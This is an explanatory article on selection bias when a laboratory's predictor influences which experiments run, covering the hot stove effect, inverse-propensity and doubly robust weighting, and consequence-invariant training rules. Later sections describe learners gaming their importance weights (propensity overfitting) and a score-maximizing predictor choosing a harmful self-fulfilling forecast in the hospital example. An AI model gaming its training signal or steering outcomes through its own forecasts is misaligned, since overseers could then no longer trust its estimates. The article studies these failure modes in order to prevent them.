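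Squared error would slow the recovery further, because its derivative with respect to z contains an extra factor of 2q(1 − q), about 0.02 at q = 0.01. A real network shares parameters between experiments, so results from similar compounds would also move the forecast for B, in either the right or the wrong direction.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study learning in organizations call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will afterwards avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or novel ones. People and organizations can therefore seem averse to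 risk even if no one involved dislikes it, just as a predictor can seem averse to informative experiments even if it has no incentive to avoid them.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when adaptation is slower or less precise, or when memory is less reliable, though learners then stay longer with options that really are poor. In a laboratory, a minimum selection probability makes the selector less precise in this sense. Slower learning makes a few early failures less likely to drag a forecast down, but halving the learning rate doubles every recovery time in the table.

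The bias can appear even if learners never avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it runs short. In his numerical illustration, a learner observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero, because ten later payoffs dilute a good start but only one dilutes a bad start.

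Denrell proves that, for any payoff distribution with a mean, the average is too low if better early results always lead to larger samples, and too high if they always lead to smaller ones. A selector that favors uncertain experiments would instead tend to preserve overconfident forecasts, whether too high or too low. It would neglect B after a mistaken forecast of 0.99 as readily as after one of 0.01, because both make B look settled.

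### An average that comes out too low

Suppose a laboratory has two compounds, red and blue, that each work half the time. It tests each once, then retests whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie.

If red works and blue fails, the laboratory retests red, and red's expected final average is 0.75. If red fails and blue works, red gets no retest and its average stays at zero. If both get the same result, red gets the retest half the time, and its expected average is 0.875 if both worked and 0.125 if both failed. These four cases are equally likely, so the overall expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5 for both red and blue.

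Each test has an even chance of success, so no single result is biased. The bias arises because the laboratory retests three times in four after a lucky first result, but only one time in four after an unlucky one. Retesting pulls the average toward 0.5, so the laboratory corrects high averages more often than low ones.

If an experiment succeeds with probability p, this procedure lowers its expected average by p(1 − p)/4, whatever the other experiment's success rate. If A and B replaced the two compounds, B's expected average would still be 0.4375, while A's would fall only from 0.99 to 0.9875, so nearly all the bias would be in the average for B, the harder experiment to predict.

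The bias also depends on how the data are combined. If a thousand laboratories follow this procedure, they will test red about 1,500 times and see about 750 successes, which gives the correct rate of 0.5. Averaging the thousand separate averages gives about 0.4375, because a laboratory that gave up on red after one failure counts as much as one that tested it twice. A predictor that learns one success rate for a large class of similar compounds effectively pools the tests. If it learns a separate rate for each compound, it will underestimate the rate for a typical compound.

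*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the expected average of an option's observed results is never above its true mean if the selector meets two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that a better average for an option, with everything else unchanged, never causes the selector to drop it. The second is that when the selector passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which other option the selector takes. With only two options, Exploit is enough. The bias is zero only if an option's past results don't affect how often the selector takes it.

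Several standard selection algorithms meet these conditions, including one that always picks the current leader. Nie and colleagues simulated three options with normally distributed results and means of 2, 1.5 and 1, taking 500 samples in each of 1,000 trials. The bias for the best option soon disappeared under lil'UCB, an algorithm that gives extra chances to options with few samples. When the algorithm always picked the leader, the bias levelled off before reaching zero, because the algorithm sometimes permanently stopped picking the best option after a few bad results.

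### When the bias changes sign

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call Nie and colleagues' title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". Nie and colleagues' theorem applies when the option and the number of rounds are both chosen in advance. But a laboratory often stops when it gets a good result and reports on the option that did best, and both habits push the average up.

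The table shows how much these details matter for the red and blue compounds. The first four rows cover a laboratory that tests each compound once and then does one retest.

| What the laboratory does | Average it reports | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Retests the leader | Red's | 0.4375 |
| Retests a compound chosen by coin toss | Red's | 0.5 |
| Retests the one that did worse | Red's | 0.5625 |
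| Retests the leader | That of the compound it retested | 0.625 |
| Tests red until it works once, then stops | Red's | 0.693 |

The first and fourth rows describe the same tests. Red's average is too low across all laboratories, but a laboratory that reports only the compound it pursued will overstate that compound's success rate. The compound it passed over has an expected average of only 0.25.

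Shin and colleagues derive a formula that covers any selection rule and any stopping rule, as long as the option is named in advance:

bias = −Cov(average, number of runs) / expected number of runs.

The average is too low if an option with good results tends to get more runs, and too high if it tends to get fewer. For red, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of runs is 1.5, so the bias is −0.09375/1.5 = −0.0625. When the laboratory stops at the first success, a high average goes with a small number of runs, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

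When a procedure both favours good results and stops because of them, it can be hard to guess whether its estimates will be too high or too low. Shin and colleagues prove that if the lil'UCB algorithm runs until one option has received enough of the samples, its estimate of that option's mean is always biased upward. In a laboratory, the same records can therefore make most experiments look worse than they are and the eventual favourite look better.

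### When selection does no harm

These biases are averages over many repetitions of the whole procedure. A predictor usually learns from one set of records, and the selector's preferences need not distort what can be inferred from it. As before, the probability of the full record is the product of the selector's choice probabilities and the probabilities of the results. The choice probabilities depend on earlier records but not on the unknown success rates, so they cancel when comparing how well two possible success rates fit the record. If red worked once in two tests, the likelihood of a success rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), whether the laboratory retested the leader, retested the loser or tossed a coin.

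Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave general conditions for ignoring the process that decides which data are missing. In a laboratory, the missing data are the results of experiments that nobody ran. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, restate these as two conditions that are together sufficient for likelihood and Bayesian inference. First, given the observed data, whether a result is missing must not depend on what it would have been. Second, the parameters of the selection process must have no prior connection with those of the results. A program that selects experiments using only the recorded data, plus random numbers if needed, meets both.

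According to Rubin, inferences based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples need stricter conditions. This is why red's average can be biased even though the likelihood is correct.

Bayesian forecasts can be correct on average and still fall below the mean more often than above it. Suppose red's success rate could be anything from zero to one with equal probability, and the laboratory retests red only if the first test works. The Bayesian forecast is 1/3 after a failure, 3/4 after two successes, and 1/2 after a success and a failure. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the average forecast is 1/2. Each forecast is also reliable, in that across many compounds with a forecast of 1/3, the true success rates average 1/3. Yet half of all forecasts are below 1/2 and only a third are above it. Denrell proves that Bayesian beliefs stay correct on average whatever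 the distribution, and that with normal distributions most learners still underestimate if good news leads to larger samples.

A correct posterior doesn't guarantee that the laboratory will learn enough. If a few unlucky results lead to a low forecast for a good compound, the forecast may be justified by those results, but the laboratory still misses the compound. Rubin's result also doesn't correct a mistaken starting point. The logit that begins at 0.01 behaves like a strong, mistaken prior, which only more runs of B can overcome.

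### Models too simple for the data

The likelihood argument assumes that the predictor can represent the true success rate of every experiment. Suppose instead that a very small predictor can't tell A from B and has to give both the same forecast. Its best fit is the overall success rate, which depends on the mix of experiments.

| Share of runs that are B | Shared forecast | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
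|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.745 | 0.305 | 0.830 | 0.568 |
| 10% | 0.941 | 0.089 | 1.446 | 0.224 |

When the laboratory runs B less often, the predictor fits A better and B much worse, and more data doesn't help. The average loss falls because most of the runs are now of A. A predictor with separate forecasts for A and B would learn 0.99 and 0.5 from either mix, given enough runs.

Simulations in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) show the same dependence on the model. The simulated researcher fitted curves to data from 100 trials, choosing each trial either at random or for its expected information, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With the right family of curves, choosing informative trials reduced the error faster, but both methods ended up equally accurate. With the wrong family, such as straight lines for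 data from a more complicated curve, the model trained on informative trials generalized worse than the one trained on random trials.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) show mathematically in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a misspecified model's error depends on how representative the training data is and also on a separate effect, which they call error amplification or de-amplification. Making the chosen experiments more representative may therefore not be enough.

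Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit many experiments at once, and the evidence on them is more mixed. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) points out that a model trained on deliberately chosen data minimizes the wrong average loss. In linear regression on curved data, this made the fit noticeably worse, and weighting the data to undo the selection largely repaired it. But the same weighting slightly worsened networks of about 80,000 parameters trained to recognize handwritten digits.

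Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, overfitting, which makes a network's training loss lower than its loss on new data. Their selectors favoured difficult images, which raised the training loss, so the two biases partly cancelled, and removing only the selection bias left the effect of overfitting in place. In a laboratory loop that drifts toward easy experiments, selection and overfitting would both make the training loss too low, so the case for leaving the selection bias uncorrected is weaker there than in ordinary active learning.

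Builders may not be aware of the problem. Farquhar and colleagues checked fifteen highly cited papers that used active learning with neural networks on images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

### Reasons for selection that nobody recorded

Unrecorded information can mislead even a flexible predictor. Suppose half the samples of B turn cloudy during preparation. Clear samples succeed 80% of the time and cloudy ones 20%, so B succeeds half the time overall. A technician runs every clear sample but discards three quarters of the cloudy ones without recording why. The remaining samples succeed 68% of the time. A predictor trained on the records will learn that figure, and more data collected this way will make it look more certain without correcting it.

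This breaks Rubin's first condition, because the chance that a result is missing depends on something that also affects the result and isn't in the data. If the technician records whether each sample is cloudy and the predictor receives that information, it can learn the correct rate for cloudy samples and for clear ones, then combine them to get 50%. An automated laboratory can have the same fault if, for example, thick samples clog a robot's needle and the software stores nothing when a run aborts.

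Unrecorded knowledge about a whole compound has a different effect. A chemist may avoid certain compounds because of failures that were never entered in the database. The recorded success rates are still accurate for the compounds the laboratory does run, but a predictor that generalizes from them will be too optimistic about the ones the chemist avoided.

### Human-chosen and randomized chemical reactions

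In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured how much selective data can harm a predictor in a laboratory. They studied reactions that use amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules, to help grow metal oxide crystals. Chemists had reported 5,010 such crystal structures using 415 amines, and the most popular 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. Reaction conditions also varied little. Over three years, students in the researchers' laboratory had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at pH 8.

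To test whether the popular choices worked better, Jia and colleagues ran 548 reactions on 55 amines, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within physically sensible limits. About ten random reactions per amine produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 unpopular or unreported ones (75%). The difference could be due to chance, so the experiments did not support the chemists' preferences.

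They then trained one group of models on human-chosen reactions and another on random reactions, using the same 37 amines for both. They tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that appeared in neither training set. The table compares the best model from each group.

| | Human-chosen reactions | Random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy on the test | 69% | 79% |
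| AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |

The model trained on human choices was worse despite having more data, and it was clearly too pessimistic. The two models disagreed on 23 test reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all of them, but 16 succeeded, as the other model had predicted. For two of the seven amines that could form good crystals in the test, the model trained on human choices missed every success, so a laboratory that followed its predictions would have missed those materials.

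Jia and colleagues carried out another 100 syntheses where only one of the models predicted success. For two amines, they tested 20 such predictions from each model. The model trained on human choices was right in 16 cases, and the model trained on random reactions in 12. For another six amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one worked for each amine. Training on human-chosen data therefore produced a model that did well on a narrow range of reactions but missed successful reactions elsewhere.

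The evidence for the pessimism is stronger than the evidence for the gap in accuracy. If the models had been equally accurate, their 23 disagreements would have split at least as unevenly as 16 to 7 about 9% of the time. The test reactions also came from the same random procedure as one of the training sets, which favours the model trained on that set. A test on reactions that chemists normally choose might have shown a smaller gap or none. But a laboratory that wants new materials needs good forecasts for reactions that chemists don't normally choose.

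People chose the skewed reactions in this study, so it doesn't measure how far a predictor would skew its own data. Comparable results from self-driving laboratories are hard to find. Such a laboratory could run the comparison by choosing some of its experiments at random and training a second predictor only on those.

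## Correcting the bias with known selection probabilities

Nobody knows how likely the chemists were to choose each reaction they reported. A laboratory that uses a program to select experiments can know how likely each experiment it runs was to be chosen, and can use these probabilities to correct for the effects of selection.

1. The selector chooses at random. It may favour some experiments, but every candidate has a chance.
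2. The program records each candidate's selection probability when it makes the choice.
3. An analyst divides each result by the probability that its experiment had of being run.
4. The analyst checks that the weights average about 1.

Reconstructing the probabilities later is risky because retraining replaces the predictor whose forecasts produced them. The recorded probability must also account for every step before the run that affects selection. If the program picks B with probability 0.2 and a technician vetoes half of those picks at random, B's selection probability is 0.1.

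### Why the weights remove the bias

The method comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) deals with samples in which some members of a population are more likely to appear than others. If a household has a one in ten chance of being surveyed, its answer counts ten times, because it represents ten such households.

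In a laboratory loop, the probabilities also depend on earlier results. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give a short proof that the weights still work. Let e be the probability that red gets the next test, given the record so far, and let μ be red's true success rate. The score for that round is Y/e if red runs and gives result Y, and zero if red doesn't run. Given the record, the expected score is

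e × (μ/e) + (1 − e) × 0 = μ.

This holds for every possible record, so it also holds on average over all records. The average score over T rounds therefore has expected value μ, even though each round's probabilities depend on earlier results.

The proof requires that e is never zero, that T is fixed in advance, and that, given the record, the choice doesn't depend on what the result would have been. An ordinary average is biased because it divides by the number of times red ran, which depends on red's results. If a laboratory stops when the results look good, T also depends on the results, and the guarantee no longer holds.

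The weights should average 1 over all rounds, counting a zero whenever red doesn't run, as setting every result to 1 in the same calculation shows. If red's probability is always 0.1, the average weight after 900 rounds has a standard error of 0.1, so an average of 1.4 would be strong evidence that the recorded probabilities are wrong.

### The cost in variance

In the earlier example, a laboratory tests red and blue once each and then does one retest. When it always retested the leader, red's expected average was 0.4375 instead of 0.5. No weight could have corrected this, because a compound that trailed had no chance of a retest. If the laboratory instead retests the leader with probability 0.9, and still tosses a coin when the two tie, red's expected average rises only to 0.45, but the weights can now remove the remaining bias.

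Red leads a quarter of the time, ties half the time and trails a quarter of the time. The average of 1/e for the third test is therefore

0.25/0.9 + 0.5/0.5 + 0.25/0.1 = 3.78.

Red's score is 1/e if it runs and works, and zero otherwise. The mean of the squared score is half of 3.78, or 1.89. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.25, leaves a variance of 1.64, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary test result. Most of the increase comes from the cases where red trails. A trailing red gets the retest and works one time in twenty, which gives a score of 10, and otherwise it scores zero.

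The laboratory was certain to test red in the first round, so that result has a weight of 1. Averaging it with the weighted third result gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.472. The first result alone is also unbiased and has a variance of 0.25, so the laboratory would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the retest.

The weights are more useful when the laboratory averages over many compounds. With a thousand compounds like red, each tested in its own pair, the weighted estimates average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.022. The ordinary averages still centre on 0.45, however many compounds there are.

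### Trading bias against variance

Clipping limits the weights. If the limit is 4, a trailing red that gets the retest and works scores 4 instead of 10. This lowers the variance of the third score from 1.64 to 0.66, but also lowers its mean from 0.5 to 0.425. A lower limit would reduce the variance further and increase the bias.

A self-normalized estimator divides the weighted total of the results by the sum of the observed weights instead of by the number of rounds. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend it for learning from the logs of systems such as search engines. Its estimate always stays within the range of the observed results, whereas a success rate estimated with ordinary weights can exceed 1. The estimator is biased in small samples, but Swaminathan and Joachims prove that it converges to the right value if the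 selector is fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports simulations in which it reduced the error in some settings where the weights became very large, but elsewhere made little difference or slightly increased the error.

A doubly robust estimator begins with a forecast m, made before the test, and uses the result only to correct it. The score is m + (Y − m)/e if red runs and m if it doesn't. The expected score is m + (μ − m) = μ, so a bad forecast can't bias the estimate as long as the probabilities are right. A good forecast reduces the variance, because the weight 1/e multiplies only the forecast's error. With m = 0.5, the variance of the third score falls from 1.64 to 0.94. A laboratory already has a predictor to supply m, and even a forecast meant to steer the selector would add only noise to this estimate.

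The name refers to what happens when the recorded probability is also wrong. If the true probability is e and the record says ê, the bias is

(e/ê − 1)(μ − m).

The doubly robust score has zero bias if either the estimated selection probability or the forecast is right. Suppose the estimated probability ê is 0.2 when the true probability e is 0.1. If the true mean μ is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.4, the doubly robust score is too low by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary weighted score. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyses how both kinds of error affect bias and variance.

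The table compares these methods' estimates for red after all three tests. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate of 0.5, so it includes both bias and variance.

| Estimate of red's success rate | Expected value | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First result only | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Ordinary average | 0.45 | 0.188 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 0.5 | 0.472 |
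| The same weights, clipped at 4 | 0.463 | 0.247 |
| Self-normalized weights | 0.452 | 0.193 |
| Doubly robust, with a forecast of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.299 |

With only two or three tests of a compound, the ordinary average has the smallest error despite its bias, and self-normalizing the weights removes almost none of that bias. Weighting is therefore unlikely to help an analyst judge a single compound, but there is good reason to use it when estimating the average success rate of a large library.

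### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An unbiased estimate can still come with a misleading margin of error. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of two equally good treatments. The trial assigns each treatment with equal probability for the first half, then gives the one that appears better to 90% of the remaining subjects.

The weighted estimate for one treatment is unbiased, but its spread depends on which treatment happened to lead. In the second half of the trial, the weighted results vary nine times as much for a treatment that trailed as for one that led. Over many repetitions, the estimates therefore form a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one instead of a bell curve. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes a bell curve, so it can be inaccurate here. This problem remains even with a million subjects, and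 a minimum selection probability doesn't necessarily remove it.

Their solution gives each doubly robust score a second weight, h, chosen before its result arrives. This weight is meant to make the total variance predictable. In the simplest version, h is proportional to the square root of e. Since a score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e, each round then contributes about the same variance. The final estimate is the sum of the weighted scores divided by the sum of the h's. For red, its expected value is 0.469 and its mean squared error is 0.191. It is still somewhat biased but has much less variance than the estimate from the ordinary weights, and the bias disappears as data accumulate.

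Hadad and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals are correct in long experiments if any selection probability that approaches zero does so more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. In simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds, intervals from the adaptive weights contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the worst option ran only about 50 times. Ordinary intervals around the sample mean contained the true value much too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. The sample mean itself often had a smaller squared error, though, as it does for red.

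These methods assume that the analyst chose the experiment and the length of the trial in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that fixed-time intervals generally lose their guarantee if the data determine when to stop. With a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once, the laboratory can stop at any time. Hadad and colleagues found such sequences reliable but often wide. The laboratory can center them on the sample mean without using selection probabilities, even if the selector never randomizes, but it needs some other information, such as the range of possible results.

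Laboratory selectors usually base their choices on each candidate's features as well as past results. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends such intervals to this case.

### Weighting the training loss

Engineers can also use weights to correct the loss on which they train the predictor. This matters most when the predictor is too simple for its data. The small predictor that had to give A and B the same forecast learned 0.745 or 0.941, depending on how often B ran. If engineers divide each record's loss by the record's selection probability, the predictor learns 0.745 from either dataset. That is still wrong for both experiments, but it is the best shared forecast if A and B matter equally. If one matters more to the laboratory, the weights have to reflect that.

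Many laboratories work through a fixed pool of candidates and run each one at most once. Farquhar and colleagues point out that ordinary weights are then biased, because the selector can no longer draw the experiments it has already run. Their first estimator, PURE, handles this by adding the known losses of those experiments to a weighted estimate for the rest of the pool. Their second, LURE, usually has a lower variance. With N candidates and M runs in total, it gives the mth run a weight of

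v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is that run's selection probability. If every remaining candidate is equally likely, all the weights are 1. Suppose a laboratory will run 10 of 100 candidates. If the first has a selection probability of 0.05, five times its share, it gets a weight of 0.27. If it has a probability of only 0.002, it gets a weight of 4.64. As the laboratory comes closer to testing the whole pool, the weights approach 1, because there is less left to infer.

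Every remaining candidate needs a positive probability of being selected. If some have zero probability, the estimate leaves out their losses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest converting a selector that always takes the top-scoring candidate into one that draws candidates with probability proportional to an exponential of their scores, or one that occasionally picks a candidate uniformly at random.

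These weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened networks trained on handwritten digits. Noisy weights don't explain the worse networks, because the weighted loss varied no more than the unweighted loss. Farquhar and colleagues found similar or slightly worse results with pictures of clothing, with a balanced set of digits and with a different type of network.

Weights can also lose their effect during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough training most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones, even with weights as unequal as 256 to 1. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical explanation for models that can classify every training example correctly. Roughly, such a model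 doesn't have to get low-weight examples wrong to get high-weight ones right. In the 2018 experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, by an amount that depended on the strength of the penalty, but dropout did not.

A flexible predictor doesn't need weights for repeated runs of a noisy experiment either, even though no model can correctly classify both a success and a failure of B from identical inputs. Weighting the training loss is therefore most useful for small models. Farquhar and colleagues also expect more benefit when the data are very unbalanced. They recommend LURE for measuring a trained model's loss on new data, even when LURE didn't help to train the model.

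### Learners that exploit the weights

If a learner can change its own weights, it may lower its estimated loss without making better choices. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. They study a learner that uses an old system's log to train a new policy for choosing actions. The estimated loss of the new policy is the average of

recorded loss × (new probability of the recorded action / old probability).

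The learner controls the new probabilities but cannot change the old ones. Suppose there are 100 situations and 100 possible actions. The right action has a loss of −2 and every other action has a loss of −1. The old system chose actions uniformly at random, and each situation appears at most once in the log. A policy that repeats every recorded action gets a weight of 100 on each record and an estimated loss of −100 or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2.

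Adding 2 to every loss makes all losses zero or positive but doesn't solve the problem. A policy that avoids every recorded action gets weights of zero, so its estimated loss is zero, which is now the lowest possible. Both failures show up in the average weight, which should be about 1 but is 100 in one case and zero in the other.

The effect was just as clear on real data. In one task with 22 possible labels, the old system made an average of 3.4 labelling errors per item. A policy trained with the ordinary weights made 2.2 errors when the losses were negative but 17.3 when the same losses were shifted to be positive. With the positive losses, the policy's average weight was almost zero. With self-normalized weights, the policy made about 2.1 errors either way.

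A predictor trained on recorded results can't exploit weights that depend only on recorded probabilities, because its new forecasts don't change them. But if engineers use the records to train a new selector and reward it for low log loss, which is never negative, it can reach an estimated loss of zero by choosing only experiments that the laboratory has never run. Self-normalizing the weights prevents this result, but *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a case where a learner can exploit the normalization too. If the old system never tried some actions, moving probability towards them shrinks the sum of the weights and raises the estimated reward. Engineers should therefore also restrict the new selector to experiments that the old one could have chosen.

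### Using predictions to choose what to measure

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines doubly robust estimates with a selector that favors cases where the predictor is likely to be wrong. The method estimates quantities such as the average across a large population when only some members can be measured. It uses the model's prediction for every member and adds a weighted correction for those measured. The variance is lowest when the chance of measuring a member is proportional to the typical size of the model's error for similar members.

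Suppose a library contains 1,000 compounds, half like A and half like B. The laboratory can test about 100 of them and wants to know the average success rate for compounds of this kind. The predictor's forecasts are accurate.

| How the laboratory chooses | Chance of testing each A-like compound | Chance of testing each B-like compound | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the forecasts in the estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.044 |
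| At random, using the forecasts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| In proportion to the typical error | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.031 |
| With those chances reversed | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.062 |

The last row represents a selector that favours predictable experiments. The weights still remove the bias, but the standard error is twice that of the best choice and larger than that of a selector that ignores the forecasts. A loop that drifts towards easy experiments therefore needs more data to correct its bias with the same precision.

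Zrnic and Candès also cover a loop much like the laboratory's, in which engineers update the model on results that its own uncertainty helped select. The estimate remains unbiased if each round's model and selection probabilities use only earlier data. Ordinary confidence intervals also require the model and selection rule to stabilize over time. In their experiments, the approach sometimes needed over 80% fewer measurements than classical methods to reach the same accuracy.

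An overconfident model can undo this advantage, because it gives a small selection probability to cases where its errors are large. Li, Zrnic and Candès's *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows this with data from a US post-election survey. When the model was trained on a small dataset, choosing whom to survey by its uncertainty gave noisier estimates than choosing at random. The paper therefore estimates the model's errors and uses those estimates to find the best mixture of active and uniform sampling. In large samples, the mixture is at least as accurate as either method alone if the error estimates are good. When the error estimates may be poor, a more cautious version moves closer to uniform sampling.

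*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) lets the selector choose each case from all those still unmeasured, instead of going through the cases in a fixed order and deciding whether to measure each one. On eight datasets, this was more efficient than the sequential method of Zrnic and Candès in the vast majority of settings, but comparisons with uniform sampling and other simple methods showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurt. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the weights to quantities defined over pairs or larger groups of cases, and to training models on such quantities. A laboratory could use this to estimate how often one kind of compound outperforms another.

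### When to weight, model or randomize

Weighting suits questions about an average over a defined set of experiments, such as a library's success rate or the predictor's loss across all candidates. The doubly robust version is usually the best starting point because the forecasts it needs already exist. An analyst should also check how many results the estimate depends on. One measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 results have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four. Clipping the weights may be worthwhile when the effective sample size is this small, but the analyst should report how much the estimate changes with the clipping limit.

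When training a flexible predictor, it's usually better to record what the selector knew, such as which samples were cloudy. Under Rubin's conditions, a predictor with the same information doesn't need weights. When a person made the choices, an analyst can instead estimate the selection probabilities from the available records and use them in a doubly robust estimate. This is riskier than using recorded probabilities, because the data can't show whether the person also relied on something unrecorded.

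Neither approach provides evidence about experiments that had no chance of running. To get that evidence, the laboratory has to choose some experiments at random. In the A/B loop, if a fair coin toss decides one run in ten, each experiment has a selection probability of at least 0.05. This keeps the weights at 20 or below. The same weights can also give the predictor an incentive to forecast honestly.

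The same share of random runs helps much less in a large library. With 1,000 candidates, it guarantees each one a selection probability of only 0.0001, so weights can reach 10,000. The laboratory can instead sort candidates into a few broad classes, choose a class at random, and then choose a candidate at random within it. This won't give a reliable estimate for every compound, but it can show whether the predictor is wrong about a whole class that the selector rarely picks.

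## Training and deployment rules that remove the incentive

Randomizing and weighting correct the data after a forecast has influenced them. A builder can also set up training so that nothing rewards a predictor for that influence. Bengio and colleagues' rules for consequence-invariant training are the most detailed for doing this.

1. Engineers fix the dataset before a training run and add nothing to it until the run ends.
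2. The training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint use only that dataset. None of them rewards, penalizes or ranks a predictor for the effects of releasing its forecasts.
3. The predictor treats a released forecast as an action, which can change later events but not earlier ones.
4. No learning signal passes back through a released forecast into the predictor.

The second rule covers predicted effects as well as observed ones, so engineers can't run each checkpoint in a simulated laboratory and keep the one with the lowest simulated loss. They can still train the predictor to forecast effects, such as how often the laboratory would run B after a forecast of 0.1, as long as they don't prefer a predictor because B would run less often.

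### Selection variables and released forecasts

In the formal model, each record includes a selection variable that identifies which statement the researchers observed. Only true statements enter the dataset, so a failure appears as "B failed on run 12". The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior given that these statements are true and were the ones selected.

The second condition matters when selection depends on something unrecorded. In the earlier example, a technician discarded most of the cloudy samples of B, and the remaining samples succeeded 68% of the time. A posterior that takes selection into account can allow for the possibility that bad samples are missing, so it would be less certain of the 68%. It still couldn't recover the true rate of 50%, because nobody recorded how many samples the technician discarded. The drawback of modelling selection is that a predictor that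 learns why experiments were run may also learn how the selector responds to its forecasts.

The third rule prevents a mistaken inference. If the predictor is told that the laboratory released a forecast of 0.1 for B, this ordinarily suggests that B had been failing, since that is the usual reason for a low forecast. But a forecast set by hand provides no evidence about B's past. Bengio and colleagues therefore train the predictor on questions that specify an intervention, written do(forecast = 0.1), which changes how often B will run but not B's history. They suggest staging small cases where forecasts affect events and adding the results to the dataset.

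When a forecast can change the result, the released number should match the predictor's own estimate of what will happen once that number is released. In the example of the technician who takes extra care over B, only 0.5625 meets this condition. In the example of the newspaper that forecasts a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% all meet it. The scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the predictor, must then choose among them using written criteria that people can audit. If no number meets the condition, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

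That last option can select a harmful forecast. No forecast is correct for the hospital that gives extra care only when the forecast risk of death is above 70%. The forecast with the smallest mismatch is exactly 70%, which a score-maximizing predictor would also choose, and it leaves every patient without the extra care. The guardrail might not block this forecast, because it compares releasing the forecast with withholding it, and patients may get no extra care in either case. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to include a rule favoring forecasts with less predicted harm, but a hospital would need to add that rule.

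### The stop-gradient construction

Some training objectives also score the predictor on imagined futures. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting such an objective into two parts:

J = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past contains the predictor's beliefs about the dataset D and its causes, and Q_future contains its predictions about what comes later. The stop-gradient, sg, treats Q_past as constant in the second part.

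Without it, training can distort those beliefs to make the future easier to predict. Suppose the records put a compound's success rate at 0.6. The predictor holds a belief p about that rate, imagines future runs that succeed with probability p, and forecasts each success with probability f. The average loss on the imagined runs is

−p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

If gradient descent can change p as well as f, it lowers this loss by making the imagined results less uncertain. With equal weight on recorded and imagined runs, p and f both settle at about 0.82, whereas with a stop-gradient on p they settle at 0.6.

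A laboratory needs this device only if it also trains on simulated futures, because ordinary retraining on recorded results has no second part. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether the construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

### Symmetry and the random walk

The formal definition uses rearrangements of possible worlds. An allowed rearrangement may swap one future for another but leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives an event and its rearranged counterpart the same probability. A training process is invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged version alike.

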